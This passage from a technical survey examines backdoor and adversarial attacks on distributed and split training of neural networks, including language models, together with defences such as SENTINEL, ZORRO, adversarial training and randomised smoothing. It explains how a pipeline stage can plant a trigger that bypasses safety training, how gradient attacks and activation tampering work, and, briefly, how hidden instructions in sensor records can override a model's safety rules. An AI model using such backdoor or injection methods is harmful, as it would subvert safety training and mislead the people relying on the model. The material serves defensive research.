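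Ersoy and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, split into four stages of four layers each. The attacker held the second stage while the pipeline fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attack hardly affected the validation loss, which measures performance on finance text kept out of training. But the share of dangerous requests that received a safe answer fell from 80% to 6% with the trigger. (The 80% is itself low. The model also answered about 20% of dangerous requests after fine-tuning without an attack, probably because training on finance had weakened its earlier safety training.)

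After the finished model was trained to give safe answers, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. This safety training used the same collection of dangerous requests as the attacker, so it should have been well suited to removing the backdoor. When the attacker had instead added all of δ at the start, the same training erased the backdoor. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Gradual additions may give the other stages time to adapt to the changed one, so that the backdoor no longer depends on a single stage, but the experiments don't test this.

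The result shows that the attack is possible, but it covers only one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position in the pipeline, so it is unclear how well the attack would work elsewhere. The attacker needs to know the base model and exactly which layers the stage will contain. The base model is hard to hide from people who are training parts of it. An attacker who didn't know the layers could prepare a separate δ for every likely split, though this would take more work. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defence, and left fine-tuning with LoRA adapters to future work.

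Each stage also had only one holder. If eight devices trained copies of the attacker's stage and averaged their changes, the attacker's additions would shrink to an eighth of their size. The attacker could multiply them by eight beforehand, as in model replacement, but the organisers could then compare that update with the other seven. This is an inference from how averaging works, and the experiment did not measure it.

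### Comparing each worker with a running average

Large volunteer networks usually have several workers at each stage, because individual machines may drop out. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses this redundancy to detect false activations and gradients without repeating any computation.

SENTINEL sends all traffic between stages through trusted machines called verifiers. For each stage s, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all d workers:

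m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) × (average of the d workers' activations at step t)

With β = 0.9, a new average of 1.20 moves a running average of 1.00 to 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.02. The running average therefore follows changes in training, but one unusual batch barely moves it. The verifier keeps a separate running average for gradients, with β = 0.8.

When a worker sends its activations, the verifier measures how far they are from the running average. It uses four measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It compares that distance with the recent distances of all the workers at the stage, and flags it if it is too far from their median. SENTINEL sets the limit as a multiple of the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. Suppose a quarter of the recent distances are below 0.8, half are below 1.0 and three quarters are below 1.2.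 The gap is then 0.4, and with the conventional factor of 1.5 the limit is 0.6, so the verifier would flag any distance of 0.4 or less, or of 1.6 or more. In practice it adjusts the factor to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

The verifier bans a worker immediately if its distance is 100 times the threshold. Five smaller violations also lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps cancel a violation. False activations from one stage also make the results of later stages look wrong, so the verifier signals the verifiers further down the pipeline not to penalize their own workers.

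The running average is important. In one test, attackers sent old activations instead of computing new ones. SENTINEL flagged every attacker and no honest workers. A version that compared workers only with the current average also caught every attacker, but about three quarters of the workers it flagged were honest, and training was badly damaged.

SENTINEL is much cheaper than duplicating all the work, which Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate would halve the speed of training, from about 13,000 tokens a second to 6,500 in one of their set-ups. Verifiers need no graphics processor and cost about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a worker. However, the organisers have to control all the verifiers, and only honest workers may take part while the system collects its first averages, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps in the main experiments.

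### What the theorem and the tests show

The theorem behind SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious and that the threshold τ is fixed. Under these assumptions, training ends up near a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. An attacker who stays under the threshold can keep training away from that point by at most an amount proportional to τ. Lowering τ reduces this error but makes the system flag more honest workers. The experiments used an adaptive threshold and a different optimiser from the one in the theorem.

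The assumption of an honest majority is hard to meet when a stage has few workers. In the main tests, each of the 16 stages had eight workers, exactly two of them attackers. If the same 32 attackers were assigned to the 128 places at random, the chance that at least one stage had four or more, and therefore no honest majority, would be more than 80%. A real network would need a smaller share of attackers or more workers at each stage.

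Dolatabadi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of banned workers who were malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious workers who were banned):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper describes the scores as consistently above 90% in one part and above 85% in another. The table gives some of the results for a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion weights. Without an attack, its validation loss was 3.82.

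| Attack | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Signs of all activations flipped | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Noise added to activations | 88% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Signs of all gradients flipped | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs of 1% of gradient entries flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

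SENTINEL missed all four attacks that flipped the signs of gradients, two of which are in the table. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks it misses do little damage. That is broadly true compared with a loss of 10, but a rise from 3.82 to 3.99 still increases perplexity from about 46 to 54, which someone paying for the training would probably notice.

The scores also fell in other tests. F1 was 87–90% when three of the eight workers at each stage were attackers and the attacks were mixed. For a model with 4 billion weights, it was about 80%, because nearly a third of the attackers went undetected. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL completely missed noise added to activations, and when workers sent old activations, most of those it banned were honest. The final loss stayed close to normal in these larger tests, so SENTINEL is better at protecting training from severe sabotage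 than at identifying everyone responsible.

### Would SENTINEL notice a slow change to the weights?

Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, and they list backdoors among the threats that their method does not address. What follows is therefore inference from how SENTINEL works.

If the attacker holds the only copy of a stage, SENTINEL would probably miss the change, because the running average would follow the attacker's values. After 25 steps, older values make up only about 7% (0.9^25) of the average. By the time the attacker makes another addition, the average already reflects the previous ones. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the stage has no honest majority.

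With seven honest workers at the same stage, the average would stay close to normal, and a change in the eighth worker's copy would be more likely to stand out. But the verifiers would mostly see ordinary training examples, and the attacker has trained the stage to behave normally on those. To plant the backdoor in all eight copies, the attacker would also have to get the change into the update that the workers average. SENTINEL doesn't check this averaging, and once all eight copies contained the backdoor, comparing their activations would reveal nothing. Robust aggregation would have to catch the change, and it would have the same weaknesses here as in federated learning.

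In one test in the SENTINEL paper, the attackers knew how the verifiers computed their averages and sent activations or gradients that drifted towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them, but this doesn't show that it would catch a backdoor. Without SENTINEL, this attack raised the loss to nearly 7.8, while Ersoy and colleagues' attack barely changed it. SENTINEL tends to catch attacks that do a lot of damage to ordinary training, and a good backdoor does almost none. The theorem has the same limit, because it concerns the loss on training examples and not the model's answers to a trigger that those examples don't contain.

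Lu and colleagues' duplicated layers might do better. The next stage's copy of the attacker's layers would receive only the honest updates, so its outputs would stop matching the attacker's after the first addition. But the check needs some tolerance because different processors round numbers differently, and a small enough addition might fall within it. An attacker who also held the next stage could ignore the mismatch. Lu and colleagues tested their defence only against flipped signs.

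### A client that never sees the labels

In split learning, the client holds the first stage and supplies the data, so it can also poison its own examples. It may still lack the labels, as is common in vertical split learning, where the clients hold different data about the same people. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop that train a credit-scoring model together. Each runs its own layers on its own records and sends the activations to a server that combines them.

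To plant a backdoor that makes the model approve certain applicants, the shop can add a fixed pattern to the activations of customers who repaid their loans, so that the server's layers learn to associate the pattern with repayment. Only the server has the repayment labels, but the gradients it returns may reveal them. If the model predicts a probability p of repayment, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the model's score is p − y, where y is 1 for a customer who repaid and 0 for one who didn't. With p = 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 for the first customer and +0.6 for the second. In a simple model, the shop therefore receives gradients that point in opposite directions for the two groups, and it can work out which group repaid if it knows the history of one customer.

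*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for clients in this position. According to AntTech's short notice about the paper, also titled *VILLAIN*, the client infers the labels and then plants the backdoor. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), which proposes a defence for vertical split learning, adds that the attacker leaves its raw data unchanged and carefully adjusts the activations it sends so that they avoid detection. A check of the client's records would therefore find nothing wrong. The client also takes part whenever the finished model makes a prediction, so it can itself insert the trigger into the activations.

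Inferring labels may be the hardest part. In *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) object that earlier attacks relying on label inference needed a lot of extra information that attackers rarely have. The example above is easy because it has only two classes and a simple server. The server can look for duplicated activations or weaken a trigger by smoothing the activations. Bai and colleagues considered both defences, but they report that VILLAIN withstood common methods of detecting and removing backdoors, as well as defences adapted to the attack.

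A malicious server seems to have a harder task, because it can't put a trigger into the clients' inputs. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tried two methods, one using a substitute for the client's layers and the other using an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input). Split learning was highly resistant to both. Other researchers have since published server-side attacks, so this resistance may not extend to better methods.

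### Clients that inspect their own layers

When several clients have the same kind of data, they often take turns training. Each client trains the first and last layers (the head and tail) together with the server's middle layers, then passes the head and tail to the next client. A malicious client can pass on a backdoor this way. The server can't inspect the head or tail, because the clients keep them private to protect their data.

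*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) makes each client inspect its own work and prove that it did so. The clients pass along a queue of three saved versions of the head and tail instead of just the latest. Each client trains from the version that looks safest, adds its result to the queue and gives all four versions a risk score. It then removes the version with the highest score and marks the one with the lowest for the next client to use.

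To compute the score, the client arranges the changes to the weights in a square grid and applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns across the grid from fine detail. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for the broad patterns. Sheybani and colleagues argue that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so inserting one changes the weights in large, broad patterns.

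The scores also need to favour newer versions, or the clients might keep returning to an old one. ZORRO therefore multiplies the newest score by 0.7 and divides the oldest by 0.7. The first two rows of the table show an honest new version, and the last two show a poisoned one.

| | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, raw scores | 10 | 11 | 9 | 12 | |
| Honest, adjusted | 14.3 | 11 | 9 | 8.4 | Remove the oldest, continue from the newest |
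| Poisoned, raw scores | 10 | 11 | 9 | 30 | |
| Poisoned, adjusted | 14.3 | 11 | 9 | 21 | Remove the newest, continue from the third |

A malicious client has a reason to lie about its scores, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its private numbers. The client first gives the server a fingerprint of its new layers. It then proves to the server and the next client that it calculated the scores from layers with the recorded fingerprints and chose correctly. If the proof fails, the others know which client cheated and can exclude it. A client that follows the rules should remove the backdoor through its own calculation.

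Proving every step of the cosine transform would be slow because the transform multiplies large matrices, so ZORRO uses a shortcut. To check that C = AB, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, and the client shows that Cr = A(Br). For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B swaps the two entries in each row, then C should have rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). With r = (1, 1), Cr and A(Br) are both (3, 7). If the client had changed the last entry of C from 3 to 5, Cr would be (3, 9) and the check would fail. A false C can pass by luck, but choosing r at random makes this very unlikely. Sheybani and colleagues found the shortcut about 100 times faster than computing the whole transform inside the proof.

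Most tests of ZORRO used ten clients, two of them malicious. The tests covered image classifiers and one tabular dataset about forests. All figures in the next table are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with ZORRO | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack with ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 4.5 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| MNIST | 100.0 | 37.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
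| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 1.4 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 0.1 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Forest Cover Type | 87.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The 37% on MNIST is an average of three runs, only one of which had a high rate. Sheybani and colleagues say ZORRO had removed every poisoned version in that run too, so the clean model probably happened to mistake the trigger, a white rectangle, for the attacker's chosen digit. This is plausible, but their headline claim of less than 6% still does not hold for every dataset.

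Simpler defences were less effective or made the model less accurate. Limiting the size of the changes and adding noise still left an attack success rate of 50%. Grouping similar updates and discarding the outliers reduced it to 4.7%, but the model's accuracy fell to 52% because the clients kept going back to old versions. With very uneven data, ZORRO's accuracy was almost the same as a perfect filter's. Attackers who trained their layers to look normal after the cosine transform succeeded 3.2% of the time, and those who disguised their changes with noise 6.2%.

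ZORRO added less than 10 seconds for a client with 1 million weights. The proof needed less than 200 MB of traffic for up to 10 million weights, and memory use stayed under 1 GB for the largest client in the tests, which had about 420,000 weights. These timings are from a server, so a phone would probably take longer.

A language model would require much more traffic. The client would normally hold the embedding table, which has about 131 million weights in the smallest LLaMA model. If traffic kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a proof could require up to about 2.6 GB each time a client finished its turn. Clients that trained only a small adapter might avoid most of this traffic, but the experiments included neither adapters nor language models.

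The proof also covers only the scoring and selection of the client's layers. It doesn't show that the client trained on honest data or sent honest activations to the server. A client might therefore try to put most of the backdoor into the server's middle layers and change its own layers only slightly. Sheybani and colleagues recommend combining ZORRO with a defence on the server, such as SafeSplit, which looks for outliers among the clients' updates but assumes most clients are honest.

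## Adversarial samples at the input and between devices

A backdoor has to be in the weights before anyone can trigger it, but an adversarial sample works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes an ordinary input x with the correct answer y, and looks for a small change δ that makes the model f as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the same loss that training reduces, and ε limits the size of the change. For images, researchers usually limit either the largest change to any one pixel value, ‖δ‖_∞, or the overall length of δ, ‖δ‖_2. A common limit on ‖δ‖_∞ is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255, which is hard to notice. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one by reducing the loss for that answer instead.

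### One step and many steps

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

Suppose a model adds up 1,000 input values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. It labels an image with a score of 0.6 a cat. If an attacker lowers every value by 0.01, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.4, and the answer changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. Large inputs are vulnerable because many tiny effects can add up. With ten values instead of 1,000, the attacker's change would lower the score by only 0.01.

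The loss of a real network curves, so the gradient at x is only a good guide close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = clip_ε[x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t))]

The clipping step keeps each coordinate within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a coordinate can reach the limit in three steps. The attacker can use later steps to correct coordinates whose best direction has changed.

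### Text, images and sound

A token can't move by 0.01, because it can only stay as it is or become a different token. Gradients still help the attacker, since a language model first turns each token into a row of numbers, its embedding e. The effect of replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ is approximately

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇_e L

If the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 2), a token at (0.8, 0.5) should raise the loss by about 1.2, and one at (0.2, 0.9) by about 2.6. These estimates assume that the loss changes linearly between the two tokens, which is often wrong over such a large distance. The attacker therefore uses them to shortlist replacements and runs the model only on those. Without a shortlist, the attacker would have to test about 640,000 single-token replacements for a passage of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

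A small change to a text is also harder to define. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and then the model should change its answer. Researchers may limit the number of replaced tokens or require the meaning to stay the same. Neither limit matters to someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot and doesn't mind if their prompt looks strange.

Attackers can write some hostile text without using gradients. *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Bui, Trinh and Kim, 2025) describes language models that help run telephone networks and read control messages and sensor records. An attacker can hide instructions in those records that override the model's safety rules.

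A model that accepts pictures or sound again gives the attacker continuous values to alter. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one second of speech often has 16,000. The model converts these into vectors like those it uses for tokens, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients from the written answer back to the pixels. Adding image input to a language model therefore opens it to FGSM and PGD, even if its text input is hard to attack.

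### Attacks that transfer from a copy

A customer of a remote service lacks the model weights needed to calculate gradients, but can still design adversarial samples on another model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the remote model. The other model might be a stolen copy, an imitation trained on the service's answers, or the public model on which the service is based.

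The copy doesn't have to be exact. In the linear example, the attacker needs only the sign of each weight. If the copy has the right sign for 800 of the 1,000 weights, the correct moves add 0.8 and the wrong ones subtract 0.2, so the score still shifts by 0.6. A copy with only half the signs right would not shift the score at all.

Since 2023, researchers have transferred adversarial text from open language models to commercial chatbots, and success rates vary widely by chatbot. Measurements for split models, however, come from much smaller image classifiers.

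*Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) studies a model split between a device and a server. The attacker has neither part but can read the activations passing between them. The attacker trains a two-part stand-in model, whose first part learns to reproduce the intercepted activations while the whole stand-in learns to reproduce the final answers.

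Samples designed on this stand-in using PGD and a limit of 8/255 fooled the target 96% of the time, compared with 61% for a stand-in trained without the activations. Rossolini and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the stand-in to decide which queries to send to the target. Against ResNet56, a 56-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the activations raised this attack's success rate from 69% to 96%, with a limit of 1.0 on the overall length of the change. The stand-in was a VGG16, a network of a different design.

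An eavesdropper first has to work out how the intercepted data is organised. Image classifiers arrange their activations in grids, but devices often send them as one long list. Rossolini and colleagues recover the grid's shape from the covariances between entries, which measure how much they rise and fall together. Neighbouring points in a grid tend to have similar values, so if entries eight places apart have strong covariances, the rows are probably eight entries long.

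To train the stand-in, the attacker also needs to match activations with the images that produced them, perhaps by showing a camera their own pictures. A language model would be easier to attack in one respect, because its activations have a fixed width, which is public for any open model.

### What one part of the model is worth

The owner of a device that runs the first layers has more access than an eavesdropper, but still can't calculate the loss at the end of the model. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (2024) instead trains small classifiers on the activations that the device produces. The attacker then looks for a change that makes those classifiers choose a wrong class, and relies on the server's layers making the same mistake.

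The attack is universal, meaning that a single δ works on many inputs, so an attacker can calculate it once and add it to everything a camera sees. On ImageNet, the changes transferred strongly to the server's unknown layers. The researchers also examined how well an attacker who has only the first layers could steer the model to a chosen wrong answer.

In *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) study a malicious server that holds only the middle layers of a model, without the layers that take in the image or those that produce the answer. Ten clients and the server trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The clients held the first two layers and the last one, and the server held the 15 between them. After training, the server handed over its layers and the clients used the complete model. Fan and colleagues give the example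 of an attacker who might want to mislead a medical system to collect an insurance payment.

During training, the server builds a substitute for the clients' first layers. It feeds its own images x̃ into the substitute and compares the results with the activations h_1 that the clients send:

L_sim = ‖f̃_1(x̃) − h_1‖²

The server trains the substitute to reduce this difference. It also adds α times the gradient of L_sim to the gradient it returns to the clients, so their layers move towards the substitute. The clients can't tell from the gradient alone that the server has added anything.

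Once training ends, the attacker joins the substitute to the server's layers. This stand-in produces no final answer, so the attacker can't raise the ordinary loss. Instead, the attacker changes the image until the output of the server's layers, o′, points in a different direction from the original output o, as measured by their cosine similarity:

(o · o′) / (‖o‖ ‖o′‖)

The next table gives the results when the server had 4,096 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset.

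| Strength of the added gradient (α) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Percentage points lost on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 26.5 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 35.2 |
| 100 | 77.3% | 41.6 |

Most of the attack's strength comes from tampering with the training. When the server returned honest gradients (α = 0), the model lost 15 points, less than half its loss with α = 1. This makes sense because L_sim compares activations from two unrelated images. Alone, it provides little information about how the clients' layers process any particular image, but it can still pull the substitute's layers and the clients' layers towards each other.

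The server needed little data. With α = 1 and 128 images, the attack lowered the model's score by 14 to 20 points, depending on the source of the images, and its effect levelled off at around 2,000 to 4,000 images. With larger samples, images of house numbers worked least well, but the model still lost 28 points. Fan and colleagues think even these images worked because the first layers mostly detect simple features that many kinds of pictures share.

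Clients can make the attack harder by keeping more layers. When their first part was four times as deep, the loss fell from 29.9 to 15.9 points with images from CIFAR-10, or to 18.6 points if the server's substitute was also deeper. Extra layers also made clients harder to clone in *UnSplit*, but the client's device then has to do more of the computation.

Fan and colleagues allowed a large change of up to 0.3, which is nearly ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They did not test random changes of the same size, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to heavy noise of any kind. The method as written also starts with δ = 0, where the two outputs are identical and their cosine similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the single step they used would leave δ at zero. The experiments presumably started from a small random change instead.

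They compared their attack with two ordinary transfer attacks, which train a complete stand-in on labelled images. With 1,024 images, the transfer attacks lowered the model's score by 19 and 21 points, while their own attack lowered it by 31. With 4,096 images the gap was smaller: the transfer attacks lowered the score by 24 and 25 points, and their own by 30. The transfer attacks used the settings from their original papers, so it is unclear whether all three attacks had the same limit.

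AdvUSL, a 2024 attack on U-shaped split learning, tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer. As Shabbir and colleagues describe it, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the input by gradient steps, with a limit on how much any value can change. Knowing the architecture of the clients' layers helps, and the attacker needs data similar to the clients' data, but not the same data. Their short account doesn't give a success rate, so we can't tell from it whether a targeted attack is much harder than Fan and colleagues' untargeted one.

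All of these results on split models are for image classifiers. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, several hundred times fewer than a 7-billion-weight language model, and it chooses from ten answers instead of writing text. The results make it plausible that partial access also helps an attacker against a large model, but they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

### Changing the activations themselves

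An attacker who can reach a cut doesn't have to alter the input. The next stage should receive h, and the attacker makes sure that it receives

h′ = h + δ

No person looks at activations, so the perturbation δ doesn't need to be small to go unnoticed by people. A limit on its size matters only if the receiver checks for unusual values.

Shabbir and colleagues define an adversarial attack on split learning as one that moves the activations as far as possible from h within a limit, or towards the activations of a chosen target. But the two attacks they cite, AdvUSL and the one by Fan and colleagues, both add δ to the input image. The results of these two attacks therefore don't measure what an attacker could do at the cut during use.

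Three kinds of attacker could change h, with very different degrees of control.

| Source of the change | Control over δ | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who alters a transmission | Exact, if the outsider can read and rewrite the data | Encryption and authentication |
| Device that produces the activations | Complete | Someone else has to check its work |
| Interference on a radio channel | Rough, because the channel distorts it | Error checks and changing conditions |

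An outsider may do damage without understanding the data. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which would probably wreck the answer. But to steer the model towards a chosen mistake, the outsider needs to know h and have a good approximation of the later layers.

The device that produces the activations can mount a much simpler attack than an optimised one by sending activations computed from a different input. For example, a device that runs the first stage of a model that screens messages for fraud can compute the activations for a harmless message of the same length and send those instead. The later stages then correctly classify the harmless message but never process the original. The device needs only its own weights to do this, and every value looks normal because the activations come from a real text.

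### Interference on a radio channel

A radio channel weakens a signal and adds noise. If a sender transmits activations h directly as signal strengths, the receiver gets c·h + n, where c is the channel's gain and n is the noise. The receiver divides by its estimate ĉ of the gain:

h′ = (c/ĉ) h + n/ĉ

If the true gain has fallen to 0.8 while the receiver still uses 1, activations of (2, −1) arrive as (1.6, −0.8). An attacker could disturb the gain or transmit a signal that adds to n.

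Most radio links, however, send data as bits in packets, with checks that detect errors. If interference damages a packet, the receiver discards it and requests another copy, so the attacker causes a delay instead of introducing a carefully chosen δ. Subtle interference is a danger mainly for research designs that transmit activations as analogue signals, and for models whose input is itself a radio measurement.

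Bui and colleagues consider adversarial samples between devices in networks that use the same radio signals to carry messages and to sense the surroundings, much as radar does. An attacker could use FGSM or PGD to design a weak waveform and broadcast it from a hijacked device to distort what the network senses. The attacker could also record a genuine signal and replay it later, so that a vehicle reacts to outdated information about the road. In a swarm of drones, forged signals from one drone could mislead the rest.

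Bui and colleagues tested Port-LLM, which uses a language model to predict which position, or port, an antenna should switch to for the best signal. They report that altered inputs easily misled it. This is one of the few test cases that involve a language model, but predicting antenna positions is very different from answering questions in text, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

Yang and colleagues argue that the unpredictability of wireless channels makes models more vulnerable. They also describe hijacked devices that inject small disturbances at intervals, so that performance declines gradually and the cause is hard to distinguish from ordinary interference. But unpredictability also hinders the attacker, whose signal reaches the receiver through its own channel, which may reverse it. In the linear example, a reversed signal would raise the score by 1 instead of lowering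 it, making the "cat" classification more certain. Yang and colleagues suggest deliberately randomising the channel to reduce an attacker's control.

### How later layers change the disturbance

The same δ can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the remaining layers do with it. If δ is small, its effect on the output is approximately

J_K ⋯ J_(k+1) δ

Here J_i is a matrix that shows how much each output of stage i changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. Suppose every stage triples the first activation and halves the second. After three stages, a change of 0.1 to the first grows to 2.7, while the same change to the second shrinks to 0.0125. An attacker who knows the later layers therefore puts δ in the directions they amplify. Without that knowledge, the attacker may waste much of the change on directions that the layers shrink.

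The RMSNorm step in a modern language model removes disturbances that only rescale a row, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same input to the rest of the block. A wrong estimate of the radio gain would therefore have little effect on the block's main calculation. A change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would still affect it, because the row's direction changes even though its size does not.

Residual connections have the opposite effect, because they carry δ past a block even if the block's own calculation suppresses it. Fan and colleagues suggest this is one reason DenseNet, a classifier with many such connections, lost 39.6 points in their tests while ResNet18 lost 29.9. MobileNet lacks DenseNet's dense connections but still lost 38.5 points, which they attribute to its simple, lightweight design. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

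The cache gives language models a weakness that image classifiers lack. If a device sends false activations for a single token early in a conversation, the later stages store results based on them and keep using those results for the rest of the answer, even if the device sends correct activations from then on. This follows from how the cache works, but none of the experiments above measured how much harm false activations for one token would do.

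### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial samples. At every step, the developer first finds a damaging change and then adjusts the weights to cope with it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

In the linear example, the worst possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.01 × 100 = 1. A model that relied on ten inputs with a weight of 1 each would shift by only 0.1. Adversarial training pushes a model to rely on a few strong signals instead of many weak ones. The weak signals may have been useful, so accuracy on ordinary inputs often falls.

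Finding each δ with ten PGD steps makes training take roughly 11 times as much computation. In U-shaped split learning, each step also has to pass forward and back through the client's and the server's layers, which adds 40 transfers to the usual four. Protecting the cut adds no traffic if the server holds all the later layers and the labels, because it can then look for damaging changes to the activations by itself.

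Adversarial training protects a model against the kind and size of change that the developer trained for. A model trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the picture. It may also fail when a device replaces the activations with those of another message, because that change can be large.

Channel-aware training applies the same idea to radio links. The developer simulates different gains and noise levels during training and gives the model information about the state of the channel. Yang and colleagues recommend this, along with sending data over several paths. They suggest future research on a version that combines channel conditions with adversarial samples, and expect it to add little computation. That seems optimistic, since searching for adversarial samples is the computationally demanding part of adversarial training. A model trained on natural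 fading also might not withstand interference that an attacker designed to differ from it in ways that cause errors.

### Filters and randomised smoothing

Input filters try to remove or detect a harmful change before it reaches the model. One simple filter rounds input values to multiples of 0.1 to erase changes as small as 0.01, but it doesn't reduce the total shift in the linear example. If the original values are spread evenly between the multiples, a change of 0.01 pushes about 10% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 0.1. The total shift is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as without rounding.

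For text, a filter can reject inputs with high perplexity, because token searches often produce gibberish to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter would also reject some computer code, text in rare languages and misspelled text. An attacker can include readability in the search, but the search then takes longer and the attack may be weaker.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. The defender runs the classifier many times on the same input, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ each time, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the overall length of δ is less than

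R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This guarantee holds against every attacker who stays within the radius, including one who knows the defence. But the radius of 0.64 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces a change of length about 1.74, well outside the radius. An attacker who spreads the change evenly and stays within the radius can change each value by only about 3/255.

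More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the classifier less certain. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would fall to about 0.52. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which may take hundreds or thousands of runs per input. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

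A server could apply the same smoothing to the activations it receives. The guarantee would then cover small changes at the cut, whoever made them. For a row of 4,096 activations, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.01 to each. The guarantee applies to a choice between fixed classes, so it doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes long answers.

### Why authentication stops only outsiders

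Encryption hides the activations from an eavesdropper, which removes the advantage that Rossolini and colleagues measured, but it doesn't always prevent changes to them. With some encryption methods, flipping a bit in the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted one, so an outsider could turn 0.5 into 32,768 without being able to read either number.

Message authentication closes this gap. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to compute a short tag from the activations and a message number. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Someone without the key has practically no chance of guessing a 16-byte tag. The message number stops an attacker from replaying an old message. For a row of 8,192 bytes, the tag adds about 0.2% to the traffic, so there is little reason to leave it out, even on small devices.

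The device that computes the activations holds the authentication key, so it can produce a valid tag for false activations as easily as for true ones. The tag identifies the sender but doesn't verify how the activations were computed. If a device's sensor picks up a forged radio signal, the device correctly processes a false measurement, and its message passes every check. To catch a device that falsifies its activations, another party has to repeat or verify its computation.

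### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested with an unsuitable attack. If the defence uses rounding, for example, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial sample. A researcher who ran ordinary PGD might record a success rate close to zero. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then check the result on the complete model.

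In 2025, researchers retested a range of published defences for language models, including defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed, although many of the original papers had reported very low attack success. Evaluators therefore have to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except its secret keys and fresh random numbers, and has time to try many variations.

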